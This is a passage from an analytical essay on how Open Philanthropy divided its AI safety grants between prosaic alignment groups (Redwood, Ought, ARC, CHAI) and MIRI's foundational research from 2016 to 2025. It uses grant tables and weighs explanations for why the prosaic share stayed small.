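| **MIRI** | $500,000 + $3,750,000 + $2,652,500 + $7,703,750 | **$14,606,250** |

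Redwood accounts for three-quarters of the narrow count and Ought for the rest. All of Redwood's money came at the end of the period, so the comparison looks very different in earlier years.

| By the end of | MIRI | The three groups | The three groups' share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2017 | $4.25 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2018 | $4.25 million | $0.53 million | 11% |
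| 2019 | $6.90 million | $1.53 million | 18% |
| 2020 | $14.61 million | $3.12 million | 18% |
| 2021 | $14.61 million | $12.54 million | 46% |
| 2022 | $14.61 million | $24.75 million | 63% |

MIRI's total funding was higher than that of the three groups throughout the period. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, more than twice what the three groups had received by the end of that year. The three groups overtook MIRI in August 2022, when Redwood received another $10.7 million.

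Some of this money came from Open Philanthropy's partners. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6.24 million of MIRI's 2020 grant, and Good Ventures also lists smaller amounts for Redwood and Ought's last grant. By Good Ventures' figures, the three groups received $11.6 million and MIRI received $13.1 million, so the three groups' share is 47% instead of 46%.

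The share depends more on how much of MIRI's money counts as foundational. MIRI had its own machine learning agenda, and in 2017 it began new research projects that employed engineers. In December 2020 it announced that these projects had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of the engineers left. If only half of MIRI's grants paid for foundational research, that research received $7.3 million through 2021, and the three groups' share of the combined total rises to 63%. MIRI's foundational research would still have been well ahead at the end of 2020, by $7.3 million to $3.1 million.

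### The 2021 portfolio

In December 2021 an independent reviewer of AI safety charities estimated that Open Philanthropy had made about $68.5 million in AI grants over the previous 12 months, about a fifth of the $324 million it had given to all causes. About $47 million of the AI money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank at Georgetown University. Another $12 million went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

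The estimate almost certainly leaves out Redwood, although subtracting CSET and CHAI from it gives $9.5 million, almost exactly what Redwood received. The reviewer counted 26 AI grants, so that $9.5 million had to cover more than 20 of them. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists 14 smaller AI grants from January to September 2021, worth at least $3.4 million. Together with CSET, CHAI and Redwood, they come to at least $71.7 million, which is already more than the estimate.

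Redwood's grants were probably published too late for the reviewer to count. Good Ventures dates them to November 2021, and the reviewer was writing on 20 December. If the estimate leaves them out, Redwood's share is

9.42 / (68.5 + 9.42) = 12%

rather than the 14% that comes from dividing by $68.5 million.

Adding up individual grants gives nearly the same result. The total below combines Good Ventures' dated entries with a few late-2021 grants from Open Philanthropy's list. Where the two sources differ, it uses Open Philanthropy's amount.

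| Recipient or kind of work | 2021 grants | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $46.92 million | 62.7% |
| Other policy and forecasting | $0.64 million | 0.9% |
| CHAI | $11.96 million | 16.0% |
| Redwood | $9.42 million | 12.6% |
| Other research on machine learning systems | $4.24 million | 5.7% |
| Fellowships, training and two general AI projects | $1.64 million | 2.2% |
| **Total** | **$74.82 million** | |

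The table has no grants dated February, May, June or December, so the true total was probably somewhat higher and Redwood's share slightly lower.

CSET arguably does not belong in the total, because Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* treats governance as a separate kind of work and describes its CSET grants as a way to get governments better-informed advice. Without policy and forecasting, the total falls to $27.3 million and Redwood's share rises to 35%, which is the better figure for comparing Redwood with other technical research. But Open Philanthropy could have spent the CSET money on alignment, so the 13% figure better describes the bet's relative size within its AI programme.

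Redwood's share also depends on how long the grants were meant to last. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI covered five years, and $38.9 million of its funding for CSET covered three. If these amounts are spread evenly over their terms and every other 2021 grant is assumed to cover one year, the year's total falls to $39.3 million and Redwood's share nearly doubles to 24%. If Redwood's money was meant to last two years, its share is 14%. Redwood received its next large grant nine months later, which suggests one year rather than two.

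MIRI received no new Open Philanthropy grant in 2021, but it had expected earlier grants to provide $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021. Adding that amount to the total in the one-year version reduces Redwood's share from 24% to 22%.

By the narrow count, the bet's share of new AI grants did not change much over the next two years. In 2022 Redwood and ARC received $12.2 million of about $72.3 million, or 17%. In 2023 Redwood received $5.3 million of roughly $46 million, or about 12%. This count excludes the $14.5 million that Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022 for alignment projects working with deep learning systems. Including that money raises the bet's 2022 share of AI grants from 17% to 37%.

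### Adding universities and OpenAI

The broad count includes other research on aligning machine learning systems. The table below starts with the three groups and adds one kind of recipient at a time. Each share is the row's total divided by the sum of that total and MIRI's $14.6 million.

| What counts as the bet | Grants through 2021 | Share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, Redwood and ARC | $12.5 million | 46% |
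| Adding CHAI | $31.0 million | 68% |
| Adding other machine learning research funded in 2021 | $35.2 million | 71% |
| Adding the AI fellowship, 2019–2021 | $40.8 million | 74% |
| Adding OpenAI | $70.8 million | 83% |

Apart from OpenAI, CHAI makes the largest difference to the share. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a launch grant of $5.56 million over five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists another $200,000, and the 2021 renewal was $11.96 million. According to Good Ventures, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also received $705,000 to support CHAI, after two earlier grants that the table leaves out.

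The case for including CHAI is that much of its research is about teaching machine learning systems what people want. In one 2021 project, its researchers had a program explore on its own before asking a person for feedback, to save the person's time. This is the problem Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. In another project, they set up a competition to build programs for loosely defined tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making an attractive waterfall.

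However, CHAI also worked on game theory and on general models of badly chosen goals, and some of its research had little to do with extreme risks. Open Philanthropy made the launch grant in August 2016, nearly three months before Christiano's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it. The timing would be a good reason to exclude CHAI from a count of money that followed Christiano's argument, but it is a weaker reason to exclude it from a count of money for prosaic alignment, since that category depends on the kind of research funded and not on who inspired it.

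The claim that foundational research received more of Open Philanthropy's money depends on leaving out CHAI. By the end of 2021, the three groups had received $2.1 million less than MIRI, and counting just over 11% of CHAI's money would have closed that gap. If all of CHAI's money counts, the prosaic side was ahead at the end of every year from 2016 to 2021 except 2020, when MIRI's largest grant put MIRI ahead.

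Other university grants were much smaller. About $2.1 million of the 2021 money went to researchers at five universities for work on adversarial robustness, which tries to stop people from fooling a model with specially designed inputs. Redwood's injury project was related, but academics studied robustness because it affects ordinary products, and they did not need to believe that AGI would be prosaic. A further $1.5 million for alignment research at Stanford is easier to count as part of the bet, as is the $425,800 that Open Philanthropy gave the Fund for Alignment Research to study misalignment in language models.

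The university figures cover only 2021, so the broad count is too low for earlier years. In 2021, Redwood, CHAI and the other machine learning research received $25.6 million, or 34% of the AI grant money in the table. Without CHAI, the share was 18%.

Most of the money for the AI fellowship probably shouldn't be counted as part of the bet, though the fellowship may have helped build the field. It pays for doctoral students, and Open Philanthropy lists $5.6 million for the classes of 2019 to 2021. The December 2021 reviewer checked what the 2018 and 2019 fellows had published over the previous three years. More than half appeared to have published nothing relevant to AI safety, and only two had co-written a paper the reviewer considered highly relevant. The fellowship was apparently not meant only for safety research.

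### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit. Good Ventures describes the grant as $10 million a year for three years and says most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. As part of the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were responsible for overseeing its safety and governance work. He left the board in 2021.

OpenAI employed people who worked on prosaic alignment, including Christiano and Amodei, so a total for prosaic alignment funding should include whatever part of the grant paid for that work.

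Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial too. Counting the full $30 million as a bet on prosaic alignment would therefore include money for a board seat and for making AI more capable.

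The OpenAI grant is so large that counting even a fraction of it as prosaic affects the comparison. At the end of 2017, MIRI had received $4.25 million and the three groups nothing, so counting 14% of the grant would have made the two sides equal. At the end of 2020, equality would have required counting 38%. Adding the whole grant to the narrow count, without CHAI or anyone else, raises the prosaic side's share of the combined total through 2021 from 46% to 74%.

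Without a breakdown of how OpenAI used the money, it is most defensible to leave it out of the main total and treat it as a reason to think that total is too low. The same reasoning favours including CHAI, since Open Philanthropy funded it specifically for research and training. Counted this way, prosaic alignment received roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to the two kinds of research through 2021.

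### Other donors and actual spending

Other donors changed how funding was divided in 2021. MIRI received $15.6 million from the anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Together they gave MIRI more in one year than Open Philanthropy had in five. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made about $13.8 million in AI-related grants, including its grant to Ought. The Long-Term Future Fund gave almost $5 million, about two-thirds of it for AI.

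| Source | AI-related money in 2021 | Known amount for the three groups | Known amount for MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $74.8 million | $9.42 million | $0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.8 million | $0.54 million | Not included |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3.3 million | Not included | Not included |
| Two cryptocurrency donors to MIRI | $19.6 million | $0 | $19.6 million |
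| **Total** | **$111.5 million** | **$9.96 million** | **$19.6 million** |

On these figures, the three groups received 9% of the AI money. The overall total counts $2.1 million twice, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that amount to the Long-Term Future Fund, but removing it leaves the share at 9%. Across all these donors, MIRI received about twice as much as the three groups combined, although Open Philanthropy's new grants for 2021 included $9.4 million for Redwood and nothing for MIRI.

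Spending was different again, because organisations were saving much of what they received.

| Organisation | Spent in 2020 | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.5 million | About $7.5 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| Ought | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | $2 million | $3.8 million |
| CHAI | $1.65 million | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | $11 million |

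MIRI spent more than five times as much as Ought in 2021 and nearly three times as much as Ought and CHAI combined. CHAI spent only about a tenth of what it was awarded that year, partly because the pandemic had kept its spending well below plan. A grant total for 2021 therefore greatly overstates how much research CHAI did.

Redwood's and ARC's spending has to be estimated. Redwood's total expenses later ran at about 3.3 times its wages. If its ten staff earned $200,000 on average, the five months from the start of the injury project would have cost

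10 × $200,000 × 3.3 × 5/12 = $2.75 million

ARC's two researchers would have cost at most $800,000 in salaries for a full year. With Ought's $1.4 million, the three groups' total comes to about $5 million, or 40% of what they and MIRI spent together. Adding CHAI raises the prosaic share to about 45%. Redwood would also have had some costs before August. If Redwood had spent at the same rate all year, the three groups would have outspent MIRI, but it was new and still hiring.

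### What the grant records miss

Open Philanthropy updated the amount of CHAI's 2021 grant in April 2024. The change was probably small, since the December 2021 reviewer had already put the grant at about $12 million. For the 2021 fellowship class, Open Philanthropy lists $1 million and Good Ventures lists $1.3 million. Each of these differences changes the share by at most about a percentage point, far less than the choice of whom to include does.

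Missing donors are a bigger problem. ARC's 2021 funders are unknown, so recording zero for ARC is correct only as a measure of Open Philanthropy's funding. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could not share its finances that year because the university had temporarily stopped it from raising money. Its research covered both approaches and much else, so its budget would be hard to divide even if the figures were available.

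Grant records also leave out salaries paid by AI companies. A later estimate, based on each employee costing about twice their salary, put the cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. These teams were smaller in 2021, and Conjecture did not yet exist, but even a third of that would have exceeded Redwood's grants. Most of the companies' safety research was on machine learning systems. If their spending counts, prosaic alignment probably received the larger share of funding in 2021 by any measure, although most of that money did not come from donors.

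### The mix in 2025

By May 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 grants, worth over $450 million, to reduce risks from advanced AI. It did not break that total down into prosaic and foundational research, but a list of 25 of its recent grants, several from early 2025, gives an idea of the mix. Amounts are available for 24 of the 25.

| Kind of work | Amount | Share of the listed total |
|---|---|---|
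| Governance, policy and advocacy | $14.07 million | 50% |
| Forecasting, trends and benchmarks | $8.54 million | 31% |
| Technical safety research | $4.55 million | 16% |
| Training and other programmes | $0.76 million | 3% |
| **Total** | **$27.92 million** | |

The list covers only a short period, and a few grants could go in more than one row. For example, a University of Illinois project on cryptographic proofs for AI audits counts here as technical research but would also help with governance. Ought, Redwood, ARC and MIRI do not appear. As in 2021, policy received the most money. Its largest grant, however, was $5.4 million to an Oxford governance programme, far less than CSET's $38.9 million.

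Nearly all the technical grants fund work on machine learning systems. The clearest exception, a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory, is the only grant without a listed amount. The technical share probably rose later in 2025, as Open Philanthropy made grants through a request for technical safety proposals. Redwood received $1.1 million through that request to work with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI and kept its existing requests for proposals open.

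## Why the share stayed small

Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and Dewey had rated agent foundations below other safety research. Yet by the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than four times as much as it had given the three prosaic groups. Redwood's first grants, in late 2021, made up only about 13% of that year's AI grants.

The small sums before 2021 and the small share of AI grants in 2021 have partly different causes.

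### Too few groups to fund

If Open Philanthropy gave little because there was little to fund, it should have funded new groups soon after they appeared, and those groups should have had about as much money as they could use. The records mostly fit this explanation. Ought was new when it received its first grant in 2018. The wiki entry *Redwood Research* dates Redwood's first project to early August 2021, and Open Philanthropy's first grants to Redwood are listed under November. ARC, also founded in 2021, was not looking for donations.

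In late 2021 Redwood indicated that more funding would not increase its output much. Its leaders expected trouble finding people who could lead machine learning projects, finding applied projects worth doing while the theory was undeveloped, and keeping the organisation coordinated as it grew, but they did not mention money. Ought had enough cash and pledges to cover nearly two years at its planned 2022 budget.

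An independent reviewer who examined AI safety charities' finances that December had the same trouble when deciding where to donate. Many of the organisations doing the best research were for-profit companies or already had enough money for their current plans, and others disclosed too little to evaluate. The reviewer gave to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. The charities also favoured that fund by a wide margin when asked which organisation other than their own they would most like to see funded. The next most common answer was that they generally wanted to support something underfunded.

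In 2016 Open Philanthropy called MIRI a relatively "shovel-ready" opportunity, meaning it already worked on risks from AI and could use more money. No independent group working on prosaic alignment was in that position. Dewey preferred research on learning to reason from humans, but he said little of it existed.

Christiano tried to pay independent researchers himself. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), he planned to give out about $120,000 that year. This was enough to employ one person for a year at his rate of $10,000 a month, and about a tenth of the annual value of the grant MIRI received in October 2017. By August 2017 he had allocated $70,000 in two rounds. The first, in October 2016, was $20,000 for Peter Scheyer and $10,000 each for Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey.

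He listed 20 topics, including three that his later collaborators took up:

- amplification, which Ought began testing the next year;
- worst-case guarantees for learning systems, which Redwood attempted in 2021;
- training an AI to give its overseer the information needed to judge its actions, which is close to ARC's first problem.

The research questions were therefore public four years before Redwood and ARC existed. The field lacked people free to work on them and organisations to employ those people.

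The call is weaker evidence about how many good applicants there were. Christiano had committed 58% of his budget with another round to come, so he was not obviously struggling to spend it. He also expected to favour areas he already understood, because they were easiest for him to judge, and he thought many people should pursue more traditional careers instead of taking his money. A fund run by one busy person with those preferences would have stayed small even with plenty of applicants.

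Christiano's scheme let good work attract more money. After a grant ended, the researcher could ask him what he would have paid for the results in hindsight, then sell him up to half of the credit. In his example, a researcher spends six months on a $60,000 contract and produces work that Christiano values at $300,000. The researcher then sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000, which funds further work. Christiano has since stopped making grants.

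Some fundable work was available, but grantmakers had to find and assess it. The reviewer read the applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly rejected in May 2021 and found some decent projects among them. Jacob Steinhardt also knew of academics who had received no funding, though he considered them obvious candidates.

A large funder can also help create the groups it wants to support. In October 2021 Redwood's leaders guessed that about 100 people were doing alignment research because they worried about extreme risks, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. If Open Philanthropy had looked for founders in 2017, it might have had more to fund by 2019, so the shortage was partly a result of earlier funding decisions.

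### Companies had the people and the models

Several of the people best placed to lead an independent group already had jobs at AI companies. Christiano, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, three of the four advisers who had assessed MIRI, worked at OpenAI until around the end of 2020. In 2021, Redwood's leaders very roughly estimated that companies employed about 30 of the field's 100 researchers, as many as all the organisations devoted to alignment combined.

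The companies also had the most capable models. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that some of the most useful experiments had only just become possible, mostly inside companies. Until about 2019, researchers had no accessible model that could outperform people at loosely defined tasks such as giving advice. In 2020 a team led by Christiano at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model that summarised Reddit posts better than the posters had, and no independent group was doing anything comparable.

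Open Philanthropy approved of this arrangement. In 2016 it wrote that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge work on AI capabilities, though it based this mainly on its own and its advisers' intuitions. It even gave MIRI credit for generally not drawing safety researchers away from top AI laboratories. A funder with this view had little reason to encourage people to leave OpenAI and start a non-profit, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million.

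Ordinary donors had few ways to support prosaic alignment research. Google paid for DeepMind's safety team, and the reviewer doubted that individual donations could make much difference to OpenAI's. As company teams grew, prosaic research could expand without more grants.

If a shortage of people and models was the constraint, independent groups should have multiplied once both became available, and the timing fits well. Around the end of 2020, most of OpenAI's safety team left. Christiano founded ARC, and Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on GPT-3 and on alignment at OpenAI, later led Redwood's injury paper. Developers outside the big companies had also released usable language models, including the one Redwood used to write stories. But Amodei and Olah went to Anthropic, a new company with ample private funding, so the departures created less demand for grants than they might have.

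The need for people explains the small share better than the need for large models. Ought ran experiments with volunteers and contractors, ARC worked with pen and paper, and Redwood began with a model anyone could download. Adapting an existing model also costs far less than training a new one. Someone could have started a group like Ought or ARC in 2017 without access to a company's computers.

OpenAI still argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the best models and a lot of computing power. It has an obvious interest in saying so. But it also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for independent research, on the grounds that no single organisation can make AI safe.

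### Work that others might do anyway

If a company would do a piece of research without a donor's help, a grant for it achieves little. Research is replaceable to the extent that others would do it anyway.

The independent reviewer thought the main drawback of research on existing machine learning systems was that the makers of self-driving cars and other products have their own reasons to solve some of the same problems. Its advantage is that it gets results quickly, so people can see what works. Research that directly addresses superintelligence is much less likely to attract commercial funding, but a donor who pays for it has to trust theoretical arguments that no experiment has tested. The reviewer considered MIRI's work especially hard to replace.

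Suppose prosaic research is r times as useful as foundational research, which nobody else would fund, and others would do a fraction s of the prosaic research anyway. A grant for prosaic research is then the better choice if

r × (1 − s) > 1

In the earlier example weighing grants to MIRI, r was 4 and s was 90%, so foundational research was the better choice. If s had been below 75%, prosaic research would have been the better choice.

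Cotra argued that s was lower than it looked. She knew of very few commercial projects like the ones she wanted. A company would choose tasks that were easy to do well and use whatever shortcuts suited its product, while alignment researchers needed hard tasks and methods that would carry over to stronger systems. She guessed that without Christiano, nobody would have published anything comparable to his team's summarisation research for another year or so. If so, his team mainly brought the research forward by about a year, which is valuable if AI might arrive before the research is finished.

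Cotra also doubted that a crowded field always offers less to a newcomer. A new researcher in a nearly empty field has no mentors, no colleagues to hire and no audience, so the first few people to join can make each other more productive. She thought this kind of alignment research was still at that stage in 2021.

Replaceability influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI partly because traditional funders were likely to give less to MIRI's research than to most of the alternatives. But when it made its first grant to Ought, it described amplification as neglected too. The surviving explanations of its grants therefore show that replaceability raised the amount for MIRI, but not that it lowered the amount for independent prosaic groups.

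### The risk of speeding up AI

Research that makes a model more helpful can also make it more profitable, which can encourage companies to build stronger ones. Christiano took this risk seriously and limited his 2017 call to "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. The independent reviewer likewise considered safety research less valuable if it also made AI more capable.

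Cotra thought the danger was modest because so much money was already going into AI. She put total investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the amount going into the sort of alignment research she proposed. Suppose the two figures are $20 billion and $200 million. An extra $2 million for alignment research would increase its funding by 1%. To increase investment in AI by 1% as well, that $2 million would have to attract another $200 million, or $100 for every dollar spent.

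This comparison assumes that equal percentage increases in the two kinds of work matter equally. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing much too fast could object to a smaller increase. Cotra accepted that an impressive demonstration was more likely to attract investors than a written argument, which made her somewhat less enthusiastic about her own proposal.

The worry about speeding up AI cannot explain much of Open Philanthropy's behaviour, though. Its largest AI grant before 2021 that could count as prosaic went to OpenAI, which was mainly trying to advance AI. If it had avoided Ought because of that worry, it would hardly have given OpenAI almost ten times as much.

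### Policy, universities and a few large grants

In 2021, 79% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants went to CSET, the policy think tank, and CHAI, the Berkeley research centre. Redwood received 59% of the rest. The grants to CSET and CHAI were large enough to explain why the narrow count was only about 13% of the 2021 total.

The CSET grant does not explain why the prosaic groups received so few dollars. Open Philanthropy was advising its main donors on giving away more than $15 billion, and its AI grants that year came to about 0.5% of that. It could have given CSET the same amount and still funded several more groups like Redwood. But its staff had limited time, as Steinhardt later pointed out. The reviewer thought highly of the grantmaking team but considered it arguably small for the amount it had to give away. A shortage of staff favours large organisations, and there were more of these in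 policy and academia.

Open Philanthropy also wanted more people doing technical research on AI risk, which in 2016 it called possibly one of the most important and neglected causes it knew of. Dewey thought most of the value of safety grants came from increasing the number of researchers. Universities were an obvious place to find and train them. CHAI's launch grant was larger than Ought's three grants combined, and so was the money for doctoral fellows from 2019 to 2021.

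This preference helps explain why universities received money before independent groups did. But it matters only for the narrow count, because the broad count includes CHAI and does not give prosaic alignment a low share.

### Whether late arrival dates mattered

A funder who expected AI to be decades away might have seen no reason to hurry to support prosaic alignment. In the worked example from the section on timing, a funder who gave early arrival a 20% chance and no extra weight did better by funding foundational research.

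When Open Philanthropy listed considerations in favour of MIRI in 2016, it did not include the claim that advanced AI would arrive late.

Open Philanthropy's statements in 2021 are harder to reconcile with the idea that it had held back because it expected AI to arrive late. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited the kind of research that Christiano's 2016 essay had recommended. In it, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that AI might plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people "later this century", a view that the funder as a whole did not necessarily share. Still, Open Philanthropy was expanding its support for prosaic alignment without telling applicants that AI was close.

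Christiano's own case for alignment research did not require early dates either. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that a thorough effort might cut the expected loss from misaligned AI from 10% of the future's value to 5%. So few people were working on the problem that one more could plausibly contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

of the value of the entire future. He had in mind something like a thousand people working for 20 years. The argument works because the field is small and the stakes are high, and it would fail if AI arrived before those people had time to do the work.

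Even if everyone at Open Philanthropy had expected AI within 15 years, Redwood and ARC would not have existed in 2018 and Christiano would still have been at OpenAI, so spending would probably still have been low. Expecting AI sooner might have made the funder more willing to search for founders or pay people to leave companies. Cotra thought that speeding up work on existing models would be especially valuable if AI came soon. The expectation that AI would come later may therefore have prolonged the shortage of groups, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

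### What changed in 2021

Cotra proposed that researchers practise on models containing more knowledge than some of their human supervisors had. GPT-3, for example, was trained on enough medical text to give better advice than a typical internet forum, but by default it imitated the forum. In one suggested experiment, people who cannot program would train a model to write code, and researchers would compare it with a model trained by experts. The aim was to find ways for less knowledgeable supervisors to train models as well as experts could.

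The proposal addressed several of the earlier obstacles. Cotra thought that a good software engineer could retrain for this work in 6 to 12 months and that one lead researcher could direct several engineers. Few people understood Christiano's theories well enough to design useful experiments from them, and she doubted that funders understood them well enough to judge the results. An experiment comparing two groups of supervisors would be easier for researchers to design and for funders to judge.

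When Cotra published her proposal, Open Philanthropy was very unsure whether to prioritize such work and was not accepting applications for it. By the end of the year, it was offering academics, company researchers and independent researchers up to $1 million over two years for projects on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. It would also pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. It expected to choose recipients in March 2022, so none of this money appears in the 2021 totals. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

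By 2025 there was much more to fund. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a new request for proposals, and was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It noted that many researchers had moved into safety over the previous few years. This fits the view that a lack of people and projects had limited earlier spending. But by then many forecasters also expected advanced AI sooner than they had before, so the increase in spending does not show which change mattered more.

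### How well the evidence supports each explanation

| Explanation | Low grants to the three groups through 2020 | Their 13% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few groups able to use more money | Strong | Moderate |
| Companies employed the people and had the models | Strong | Moderate |
| Large grants for policy and academic centres | Weak | Strong |
| Replaceability | Moderate, mainly as a reason to fund MIRI | Weak |
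| Late expected dates for AI | Weak | Weak |
| Fear of speeding up AI | Very weak | Very weak |

The shortage of groups ranks first because it has the most direct evidence, including statements from groups that could have asked for more money but did not. The role of companies is almost as well supported and probably caused part of the shortage. For example, if Christiano had left OpenAI in 2018, ARC might have existed three years earlier.

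The best test would be a list of the proposals Open Philanthropy rejected between 2017 and 2020, but that list is not public. If Open Philanthropy turned down many capable prosaic alignment groups, the shortage mattered much less than it appears, and replaceability or late dates could have mattered more. The known groups are also a biased sample, since a project that never found funding may have left no record.
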